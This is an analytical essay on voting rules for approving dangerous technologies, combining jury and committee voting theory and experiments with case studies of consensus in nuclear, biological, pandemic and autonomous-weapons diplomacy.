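Unanimity now does worse than majority rule on both counts, including wrongful approvals, which it is supposed to prevent. Wrongful approvals rise to 11.0% with twelve members and approach 12.8% in very large groups, because each doubter has more reason to defer to the others as the group grows.

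The result depends on the stakes. If a wrongful approval is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, doubters under unanimity consent only 13% of the time, and wrongful approvals fall to 0.14%, compared with 0.3% if the group required four consents. But unanimity would also refuse 52% of worthwhile projects, compared with 18% under the four-consent rule. Above a ratio of 149, doubters should vote "no" every time, and unanimity works as its defenders expect. For very dangerous technologies, then, the theory gives more reason to fear that unanimity will block too much than that it will let more harm through.

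### When one "yes" is enough

Bostrom and colleagues derived the unilateralist's curse for members who act on their own estimates, and they recognised that more sophisticated members would behave differently. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out how, using their example of scientists who have created an airborne form of HIV. A scientist who favours publication might reason that her decision matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others must all have seen something wrong with the idea. But if everybody reasons this way, everybody stays silent whatever they think, so the others' silence no longer suggests that they saw a problem. In equilibrium, again, scientists who favour publication publish only some of the time.

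In the essay's example of 15 scientists whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, one who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all follow their own impressions. That is still far worse than a majority vote among the same 15 people, which would be wrong less than 2% of the time. As the group grows, the risk of a harmful paper levels off, and it can end up close to zero or close to one depending on how accurate the scientists are and how sure they need to be.

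Each scientist also has to know roughly how many others could publish, and to trust them to make the same calculation. Scientists who have just discovered something dangerous may not know how many others there are or whether to trust them.

### Discussion, bias and vetoes

Jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model vote without talking first, but real jurors and governments rarely do that. If our five laboratories took an honest straw poll before voting, each would know how many had favourable evidence. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, all five would want to proceed if at least three had favourable evidence, and they would all vote the same way. Each kind of mistake would then happen 3.1% of the time, whether the rule required one consent, three or five. Nobody would have a reason to lie in the straw poll, because a false report could only lead the group to a decision the liar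 thought worse.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model. In both cases, it identifies general conditions under which jurors can rationally vote sincerely, and shows that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule. The possibility of a mistrial matters because a jury may have to be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict. One juror's vote can then also decide the outcome when all the others want to acquit, and a juror with evidence of innocence will think this more likely than all the others wanting to convict. Voting "guilty" in deference to the others is no longer attractive, because it could well turn a correct acquittal into a mistrial.

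Honest discussion is harder when members differ over how much risk to accept. A laboratory that would go ahead on two favourable results out of five might overstate its evidence to colleagues who want to see four. Feddersen, interviewed about later research for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), thought that unanimity promotes discussion less well than some people had supposed.

Strategic voting also makes a higher threshold less effective against a bias that all the members share. In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2026) consider a rule-maker who wants more proof than the members do. Their example has nine members, whose evidence is right two thirds of the time. The members would go ahead with three favourable signals, but the rule-maker wants five. If the rule requires five "yes" votes, a member with unfavourable evidence can change the outcome only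 when exactly four others vote "yes". Four favourable signals are more than enough for this member, who therefore votes "yes" despite their own evidence, as does everyone else in the same position.

Kattwinkel and Winter prove that the rule-maker's best response is to approve only if the number of "yes" votes falls within a certain range. When the two sides disagree strongly enough, this means rejecting proposals that get too many votes as well as those that get too few. An insincere "yes" then becomes risky, because it might push the total over the upper limit. They point out that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule, under which a court acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. Governments would probably not agree to reject a project because everyone supports it, but the proof shows that a higher threshold alone may achieve little against members who share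 a bias.

A more practical proposal is to keep the veto and drop the unanimity requirement. Under majority rule with a veto, a measure passes if a majority votes for it and nobody vetoes it, so a member can vote "no" without blocking it. Kattwinkel and Winter cite Bouton and colleagues (2018), who argued that this is better than unanimity when members sometimes have a private reason to oppose one of the options. Under unanimity, members have to use the same "no" vote whether they find the evidence unfavourable or expect the measure to hurt them. With a separate veto, they can vote on the evidence and save the veto for their vital interests.

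To see the size of the advantage, suppose each laboratory has a 5% chance of such a private objection, unrelated to the project's overall merits, and that it will always block a project in that case. Under either rule, private objections stop about 23% of projects. With strategic voting and equal costs, the overall results are:

| Rule | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 6.6% | 47.2% |
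| Majority, with a veto for each member | 2.4% | 25.0% |

This assumes that members without a private objection never use the veto. In the model they have no reason to, since a veto would mean ignoring the other members' evidence. A government convinced that the others are mistaken might veto anyway, and then the rule works like unanimity again.

### Juries and investors in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on experimental juries, varying the jury's size (three or six), the rule (majority or unanimity) and whether jurors could deliberate. Under unanimity, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even when their private information suggested that the defendant was innocent, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to their prediction, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants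 under unanimity than under majority rule.

These findings are compatible, because a unanimous conviction requires every doubter to vote guilty. In the five-member example, doubters consent 54% of the time, which leads to wrongful approvals 8.5% of the time. If they consented only 30% of the time, the wrongful approval rate would be 1.2%, well below the 3.1% for majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model in which people tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single mistaken "innocent" vote prevents a conviction. So the experiment supports the claim that the rule changes how people vote, but it also gives some support to unanimity as a protection against wrongful approval.

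The same effect can occur in companies. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson thought it was missing good investments, so it changed its rule to let a single partner's "yes" commit the firm. Partners then became much less inclined to vote "yes", and the change did not have the desired result. Piezunka and Schilke describe this case in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* and report ten experiments on the effect, with more than 3,000 participants.

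Participants played partners in a venture capital firm and voted on nine start-ups after reading a short profile of each. The profiles described real companies with the identifying details changed. Four of the companies had grown steadily and five had failed. In the first experiment, MBA students in teams of three to five voted without discussion and expected a grade based on their team's results. A successful investment earned two points, a failed one lost a point, and declining to invest left the score unchanged. Half the students learned that their team would invest if one member voted "yes", and the other half that it would take two.

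The table shows results from six of the experiments. The effect size d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Participants | Rules compared | Average "yes" votes out of nine | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 MBA students | One or two "yes" votes to invest | 2.86, 3.89 | 0.82 |
| 351 seminar participants | One, two or three "yes" votes | 3.74, 4.22, 4.65 | About 0.7 (one against three) |
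| 328, who could also abstain | One or two "yes" votes | 3.67, 4.16 | 0.36 |
| 232 | Three "no" votes to block, or one | 4.66, 5.26 | 0.39 |
| 410, asked what their vote implied | One or three "yes" votes | 3.49, 4.48 | 0.71 |
| 355, asked how likely their vote was to matter | One or two "yes" votes | 4.04, 4.58 | 0.39 |

People were consistently more willing to vote "yes" when the rule was stricter. The fourth row is the closest to an access decision under unanimity, since one "no" was enough to block an investment. Participants supported more ventures under that rule than when it took three "no" votes to block one.

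Piezunka and Schilke also tested a possible reason for the difference. In one experiment, all participants voted under the one-vote rule, but some first wrote a short essay about a case in which their team invested only because of their own "yes". They had to consider how the others must have voted and what this implied about the venture. These participants then supported 3.45 ventures on average, against 3.84 for those who had written about something else. Voters in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model reason about being pivotal in this way, but the effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which suggests that such reasoning explains only part of what people do.

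The change in how people voted partly offset the effect of the new rule. Piezunka and Schilke combined the results of 50 teams and found no statistically significant difference between the number of investments under the one-vote and two-vote rules (p = 0.09). Fifty teams are too few to show that the offset was complete, but the first experiment allows a rough estimate of its size. If five people each approve 32% of ventures independently, at least one of them approves a venture 85% of the time, and at least two do so 51% of the time. But students under the two-vote rule approved 43% of ventures, which raises the chance of at least two approvals to 72%. Going from one vote to two therefore reduces investments by about 14 percentage points, instead of the 34 expected if votes had not changed.

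Two of the experiments show when the effect weakens. Among 623 seminar participants, the threshold clearly affected teams that voted without talking, but had a much weaker effect on teams that deliberated first (p = 0.099). In the other experiment, 99 executive MBA participants knew more than their teammates about some ventures and less about others. The threshold strongly affected their votes on the ventures they knew less about, but had no detectable effect on their other votes. Members who think they are the best informed seem to vote as they would alone, so a low threshold won't make an overconfident expert more careful.

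### Who acts alone, and when

Investors became more cautious when one vote was enough to invest, but that doesn't tell us whether they became cautious enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in eight experiments with 1,518 people. It was concerned with cases like the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. One team made the virus and published its genome, even though other researchers might have held back for fear of misuse. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to such scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Everyone able to act had the same goal but different information.

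Lewis and colleagues found that people often acted when their own information made the action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to take an action that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The reluctance to be responsible reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

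*Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation of one of the games, describes how the game worked. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each player privately receives a clue pointing to one of the boxes and is told the probability that it is right, which ranges from 51% to 100%. Each player has to choose how reliable a clue must be before they will insist on B.

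Baldava approximates the players' behaviour with an average cut-off of about 76% in groups of three, rising to only 77% in groups of 50. The best cut-off under these rules is about 74% for three players, 82% for five and 97% for 50. Small groups were therefore about right, but large groups were far too ready to act. If 50 people all insist on B whenever they have a clue at least 77% reliable, the group will open B about 93% of the time when the prize is in A, compared with about 6% at the best cut-off. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increased the average cut-off by about four points, far less than a large group would need. These figures are a simulator's approximations to the data, so the gap between small and large groups deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

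Piezunka and Schilke similarly found no clear difference in how people voted between teams of three and teams of six, although under a one-vote rule each member of the larger team should have been more cautious. People seem to notice the rule more readily than the number of others who could act under it. This is a problem for technologies that become cheaper over time, because the number of laboratories able to act can grow without any of them becoming more careful.

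### Pressure on the last voter

Fear of responsibility can also push people towards approval. In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet (2022) examined 1,960 criminal trials in Louisiana, where ten of the twelve jurors then had to agree on a verdict. Fewer than 1% of juries finished with nine votes to convict, while 17% finished with exactly ten. Davenport and Winet concluded that jurors who could tip the group into a conviction did so to avoid a hung jury. Part of this gap could also arise because a jury with nine votes has a reason to keep deliberating, while a jury with ten can stop.

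Their experiments help separate the two. In one, 261 people voted on whether to punish somebody for selfish behaviour, and they chose punishment more often when their vote would be pivotal. A parallel experiment with 298 people found no such effect for votes to acquit. In a larger experiment, pivotal voters also came to believe the target deserved more punishment. When 505 people read about similar cases, they held a voter more responsible for the outcome if the voter had blocked a conviction than if the voter had gone along with it.

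A scientist who could publish alone may hold back to avoid blame if it goes badly, while the last member to refuse consent may give in to avoid blame for deadlock. If governments behave like the Louisiana jurors, requiring four consents out of five will protect people less than it appears to, because the fourth member will feel the most pressure once three have agreed. A secret ballot would help, and so would treating a failed vote as a decision to keep the technology closed.

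### From students and jurors to governments

None of these studies observed governments or laboratories making real access decisions. Guarnaschelli and colleagues used students, and most of Piezunka and Schilke's participants were professionals at an online seminar, with little to lose. Lewis and colleagues included policymakers and AI researchers but asked them only hypothetical questions, and the participants who played for money were laypeople. The Louisiana jurors' decisions had serious consequences, but each concerned a single defendant. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* mentions an encouraging finding by Hendricks and colleagues (2003) that experienced firms bidding in American federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse.

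The threshold effect probably runs in the same direction among governments, since it appeared among students, managers and executives and under several versions of the rule, but its size may differ. Discussion weakened the effect, and diplomats usually talk for months before a vote. Governments with their own intelligence services may also think they are better informed than others, as did the executives whose votes did not respond to the threshold.

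The largest gap is that participants in the investment experiments, and in those on acting alone, shared a goal, whereas states and competing companies often don't. A government that votes "no" may be reporting unfavourable evidence, protecting an industry or waiting for a better offer, and the others can't easily tell which. They then have less reason to treat its vote as evidence about the technology, so the pivotal reasoning that makes members defer to one another is much weaker.

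## What happens when every member must agree?

Several international bodies that deal with nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons decide by consensus, so every member government has a veto. Some have this rule in writing, while others could vote but by custom don't. They also differ in what stays in place when members deadlock.

| Body and decision | Where the rule comes from | What deadlock leaves in place |
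|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group: nuclear trade with India | The group's own procedures | India stays under the ordinary export restrictions |
| Conference on Disarmament: text of the nuclear test-ban treaty | A 1978 UN mandate and the rules of procedure | No agreed text |
| Test-ban treaty: entry into force | Article XIV, under which 44 named states must ratify | A treaty that is not in force |
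| Biological Weapons Convention: stronger checks | The working group's mandate | A ban without inspectors |
| World Health Assembly: smallpox stocks and the sharing of pathogens | Custom, since the WHO's constitution allows votes | Two laboratories keep the virus, and each country decides what to share |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: limits on autonomous weapons | Established practice and the expert group's mandate | Each state may build them, subject to the existing laws of war |
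| Wassenaar Arrangement: lists of goods under export control | The founding document | The old lists, plus whatever each member adds for itself |

In a large group, a veto is likely even if each member rarely objects. If every government had an independent 1% chance of blocking a proposal, the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would deadlock 38% of the time, and the 128 parties to the conventional weapons treaty 72% of the time. Real objections are not independent, because a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet if it knows another will block it. The number of open objectors is therefore a poor measure of the number of opponents.

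### Nuclear trade with India

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on conditions for exporting nuclear material and equipment. The group began with seven governments, which started meeting in 1975 after India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. Since 1992 the group's guidelines have ruled out most nuclear sales to countries that keep any of their nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons are exempt. India never joined that treaty and kept its weapons facilities closed, so the guidelines ruled out almost all nuclear sales to it.

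In 2005 the United States agreed to open civil nuclear trade with India in return for inspections of India's civilian reactors. Other suppliers could take part only if the group, which then had 45 members, waived its rule. A meeting in August 2008 failed because Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several other members wanted conditions, including an end to trade if India tested another weapon. The United States lobbied them hard, and India's foreign minister publicly repeated a voluntary promise not to test. On 6 September the group approved a waiver that lets members call for consultations if they think circumstances require it, but does not automatically end trade if India tests a weapon.

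So all 45 members agreed to a decision that several of them had opposed two weeks earlier. Davenport and Winet's jurors seemed reluctant to be the ones who prevented a verdict, and a small state resisting a superpower has more to lose than a juror. Supporters of the waiver argue that it put more of India's reactors under inspection. Critics reply that it rewarded a country for building weapons outside the treaty and let India save its own uranium for them. The members' consent doesn't settle whether the approval was wrong, which depends on how much weight each of those effects deserves.

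India applied to join the group in May 2016, and this time the lack of consensus blocked it. At the plenary in Seoul that June, China insisted that the group first agree on how to treat applicants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and several other members also had doubts. Later plenaries didn't reach agreement either. Membership is a bigger concession than a waiver because a new member gains a veto of its own. As a member, India could have vetoed Pakistan's application, which came a week after India's.

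The deadlock hurt India less than it might have, because the waiver already allowed it to buy reactors and fuel. Between 2016 and 2018, India also joined three other export control groups, none of which includes China. They cover missiles, conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological materials. China continued to supply reactors to Pakistan after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, arguing that an earlier contract covered them. Other members disputed this, but the guidelines are not legally binding and the group could not issue a ruling without China's consent.

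### A test ban that needs 44 ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it from 1994 to 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent forum in Geneva. When the UN General Assembly set up the present system of disarmament bodies, it explicitly required the forum's predecessor to work by consensus, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

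India blocked the finished text in August 1996. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it objected to a clause that required India's ratification before the treaty could take effect. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it. On 10 September, 158 states voted in favour and three against (India, Bhutan and Libya), with five abstentions.

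The vote bypassed India's veto over the text, but India could still block the treaty from taking effect. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect only after all 44 states listed in an annex ratify it. These states had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a list that included India. A ban without India would have restricted their testing while leaving a country able to make nuclear weapons free to test.

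By the end of 2023, nine of the 44 required states had not ratified the treaty or had withdrawn their ratification. India, North Korea and Pakistan had never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification that November. If each of the 44 had independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would have been only about 10%. The treaty provides for conferences on speeding up ratification, but these also decide by consensus and cannot remove states from the list.

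Before the treaty took effect, the signatories, who include six of the missing nine, set up a preparatory organisation and a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. But on-site inspections, which need a vote of the treaty's executive council, cannot begin until the treaty is in force. India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, and over the next quarter of a century only North Korea did. National moratoria, most of them older than the treaty, account for part of that restraint, so it is hard to say how much the treaty added.

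### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no system for checking that states comply. In 1995 a group open to all parties began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. The group worked by consensus. In July 2001 the United States rejected a nearly complete draft and the approach behind it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

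Nothing in the convention prevented the other governments from continuing without the United States. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect for the states that accept it once a majority of the parties have done so, and the other governments could also have made the protocol a separate treaty among themselves. They did neither, because an inspection system would have been much less useful to them without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry. Some also had objections of their own, which they didn't have to press once the United States had refused.

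The convention's members settled for annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and laboratory security and, after 2006, a small support office. Outside the convention, the Security Council in 2004 required all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. These measures can make a weapon harder to acquire, but they don't reveal whether a government has a secret programme, as the protocol was mainly meant to do.

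In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group covers seven areas, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and international assistance. By the end of its ninth session in August 2026, it had only five negotiating days left to finish its report before a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegations had moved into smaller consultations and made progress on a body to review new science, mostly on how often it would report. They remained far apart on transfers of biological materials, technology and expertise. Some wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep their right to restrict exports that might help someone make a weapon.

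Buchanan and Tullock described this bargaining problem. A government that wants easier transfers may not object to a science review, but it can withhold consent from the whole report until it gets a concession on transfers. Splitting the report into seven separate decisions would allow the uncontroversial parts to pass, but it would also remove the main reason for anyone to compromise on the rest.

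### Smallpox stocks and the sharing of pathogens

In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that smallpox no longer existed in nature. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, leaving two official stocks, one in the United States and one in Russia. A WHO committee planned to have both destroyed by the end of 1993. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, later postponed this to June 1999, then allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus for research until 2002. In 2002 it extended that permission without setting a new deadline.

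In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted to wait another five years before deciding whether to destroy their stocks of smallpox virus. Iran and other countries wanted the stocks destroyed, and the World Health Assembly compromised on a three-year delay. In 2014 it again failed to set a date. Article 60 of the WHO's constitution lets the Assembly settle important questions by a two-thirds vote, so no country has a formal veto. But the United States and Russia hold the virus, so a vote to destroy it would achieve little if they refused.

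The stocks remain as long as members disagree, so the side that wants to keep them only has to prevent agreement. Supporters point to new drugs and vaccines that researchers tested against the live virus. Opponents think most of this work is finished and that an accident at either laboratory could start an epidemic in a world where few people are immune. The synthesis of horsepox, a related virus, weakened both arguments somewhat. If a laboratory can build smallpox from its published genome, destroying the stocks won't eliminate the danger, and researchers who needed the virus later could in principle recreate it.

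The WHO's negotiations on sharing pathogens follow a similar custom of consensus. The Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the most disputed part, an annex on access to pathogens and the resulting benefits, for a working group to finish. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. Members had hoped to have it ready for the May 2026 Assembly. A seventh round of talks, held over two weeks that July, also ended without consensus, and the group planned to meet again from 14 to 18 September, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

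The dispute is about what a country should get in return for a sample. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries object because, according to the Hindustan Times, nobody can hold an anonymous user to a promise to share the resulting vaccine. Negotiators also disagreed about the contracts users would sign, the structure of the laboratory network and what should count as a benefit.

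Here deadlock leaves each country free to share or withhold its samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Its unilateral refusal led to a separate agreement on influenza in 2011, but in the intervening years scientists had less information about a virus that might have caused a pandemic.

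### Autonomous weapons in November 2026

Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states adopt protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have allowed one on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and then stayed out of it. But because the convention's meetings work by consensus, any of its 128 parties can stop the others from negotiating a protocol there.

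Consensus had produced some results before the conference. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate the elements of a possible agreement "by consensus", without prejudging its legal nature (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Under these elements, autonomous weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command, with limits on their targets, duration and area of use, and people should be able to deactivate them where feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought agreement had required large concessions, because the experts restated general principles of law but could not agree on which weapons to ban. This account of the elements comes from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*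 (2026).

In October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, called on the parties to negotiate an agreement. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, including China. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. These five were about 3% of the states voting for or against, but in Geneva any one of them that was a party to the convention could block the same proposal.

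The conference stalled on its first morning, 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports. Russia had used this tactic before. The parties failed to confirm their rules of procedure in 2023, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The next annual meeting had to proceed informally because Russia would confirm the rules only if the others restricted observers, according to Varella (2024), *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. A working paper in Russian, which the United Nations (2025) published for a related meeting, contains a similar condition, under which each non-state observer could speak once, informally, after governments had discussed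 every substantive item.

Governments had come to Geneva with very different plans, which 日本時事新聞 compares with what they adopted:

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 days in 2027 |
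| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | A document whose legal status remains open | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 days a year |

Negotiators reached the final deal in the early hours of 21 November. The conference president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the others settled for "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so the same governments will be able to veto it in 2028.

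Besides preventing a stronger mandate, Russia's objections disrupted the conference's other work. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped part of their final declaration, and could not formally review how the convention and its existing protocols were working. That review was the conference's ordinary task, and the next such conference is not due until 2031. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, regretted its loss at a time of growing civilian casualties, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A veto over procedure is particularly hard to interpret because other governments can answer an objection to the evidence about a weapon, but they learn nothing about the weapon from a dispute over who may speak.

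Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel resisted them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The final document does not record who objected to what. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian, accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise. Russia's conduct may have spared other governments from showing how far they would have gone to stop a treaty.

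People who wanted a treaty disagreed about the result. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, while campaigners called the new mandate watered down. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had blamed years of stalemate on states using the consensus rule to block agreement. The experts' task has progressed from listing elements to drafting a document. But according to campaigners cited in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, Los Angeles Times, 2026), armed drones that can strike targets independently are already in use in some conflicts. Without an agreement, states remain free to deploy more of them while the talks continue.

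### Ways around a veto

Governments that lose patience with a consensus body can often act without it. How much they achieve depends on whether they need the cooperation of the member that blocked agreement.

Deadlock does less harm in export controls, because governments can still act alone. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. Russia is a member, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it blocked many additions to the lists. But each government enforces the lists through its own laws and can add items without the other members' agreement. In 2024 Britain, the United States and several other countries introduced similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The American rules allow exports without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent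 controls, which gives other countries a reason to adopt them. In 2025 the European Union added items to its own list that Russia had kept off the common one.

Russia's veto could not stop these controls because Russia did not make most of the goods they covered. A few countries dominate the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, so an agreement among them can restrict access almost as well as one among all 42. But national lists can differ in their details, which creates work for exporters and gaps for smugglers, and a country outside the smaller group has no obligation to refuse a sale that its neighbours have turned down.

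Bans on weapons are harder to arrange this way. When talks under the conventional weapons treaty failed to produce strong enough rules on landmines and cluster munitions, willing states completed separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that campaigners wanted to repeat this success after an earlier deadlock over autonomous weapons, and that diplomats replied that a ban would be of little use if the countries developing the weapons stayed out.

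The landmine treaty shows that an agreement among willing states can change what most states do, but that it comes under strain when members feel threatened by a country outside it. Most countries joined, and production and trade fell sharply, although the United States, Russia and China never signed. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

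The conventional weapons treaty has its own way around consensus. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, an August 2026 paper from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, points to Article 8, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties agree, which now means at least 65, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. About 70 states, 66 of them parties, had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, so a majority may be within reach. But some of them might hesitate to start talks that Russia and the United States oppose. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore argue that even if a majority started the negotiations, adopting the protocol would still require consensus.

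### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps the states whose behaviour matters most in the negotiations. In a 2023 debate at the United Nations, one delegation called the expert group the "only and best forum" for autonomous weapons and objected to a resolution that it thought would move the subject elsewhere. A government that wants to avoid limits has an obvious reason to say this, but governments without that motive have made a similar case. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules would be effective only if all the relevant states took part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 describes the concern that a protocol without Russia, North Korea and China would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

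This argument is strongest when members would rather have no agreement than one that leaves out a rival. Britain, China and Russia took that view of India and the test ban. It is weaker when states would benefit from restraining themselves whatever the others do, for example by refusing to export a dangerous material. It also assumes that states that keep negotiating will eventually accept some limits. The expert group's report of September 2026 is some evidence for that, since neither Russia nor the United States blocked it. But Antena 3 notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its parties added a protocol in 2003, though it deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

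Consensus can also stop bad decisions. American officials saw the 2001 biological weapons protocol as one, because its weak inspection system might have given cheats a clean record. Some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would say the same about admitting India without firm criteria. Such successes are harder to count than the treaties consensus has blocked, because diplomats rarely propose anything they know somebody will veto, so many of the harmful decisions it prevents never reach a meeting.

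Because the defaults differ, a veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group guards against wrongful approval, while a veto in the talks on autonomous weapons guards against a ban on weapons that might be worth having. The United States argues, for example, that well-designed autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. If it is right, delay has prevented a mistake, but if it is wrong, any state can keep building the weapons while the other 127 wait for it to agree to a ban.

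## What happens when a majority can decide?

Under majority rule, a group can reach a decision even when some members object. The UN General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty this way after India had blocked it in Geneva. But the outvoted members may refuse to accept the decision.

Majority rule also gives members the result they want more often than any other threshold, provided nobody can predict who will side with whom. Suppose each of the five laboratories is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. A laboratory always gets its way when its vote decides the outcome, and half the time when it doesn't. If three must consent, its vote decides the outcome in 6 of the 16 ways the others can vote, so it gets its way 69% of the time. The figure falls to about 63% if four must consent and 53% if all five must.

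A permanent minority loses this advantage. If three of the laboratories always vote together, the other two get what they want only when the three want it too. A laboratory that expects to be one of those two has good reason to insist on a veto before it joins.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only one of the commission's twelve member governments, the United States, had atomic bombs.

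The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security. It would control supplies of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Governments could operate research reactors and other less dangerous facilities under licence. This would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant held by a government would be illegal, whatever its purpose. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

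Baruch also wanted automatic penalties for violations. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five of its permanent members agreed, so any of the five could block its own punishment. Baruch said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic weapons, but he would have kept the veto for everything else. The main reason was speed, since a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

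Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. In November Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

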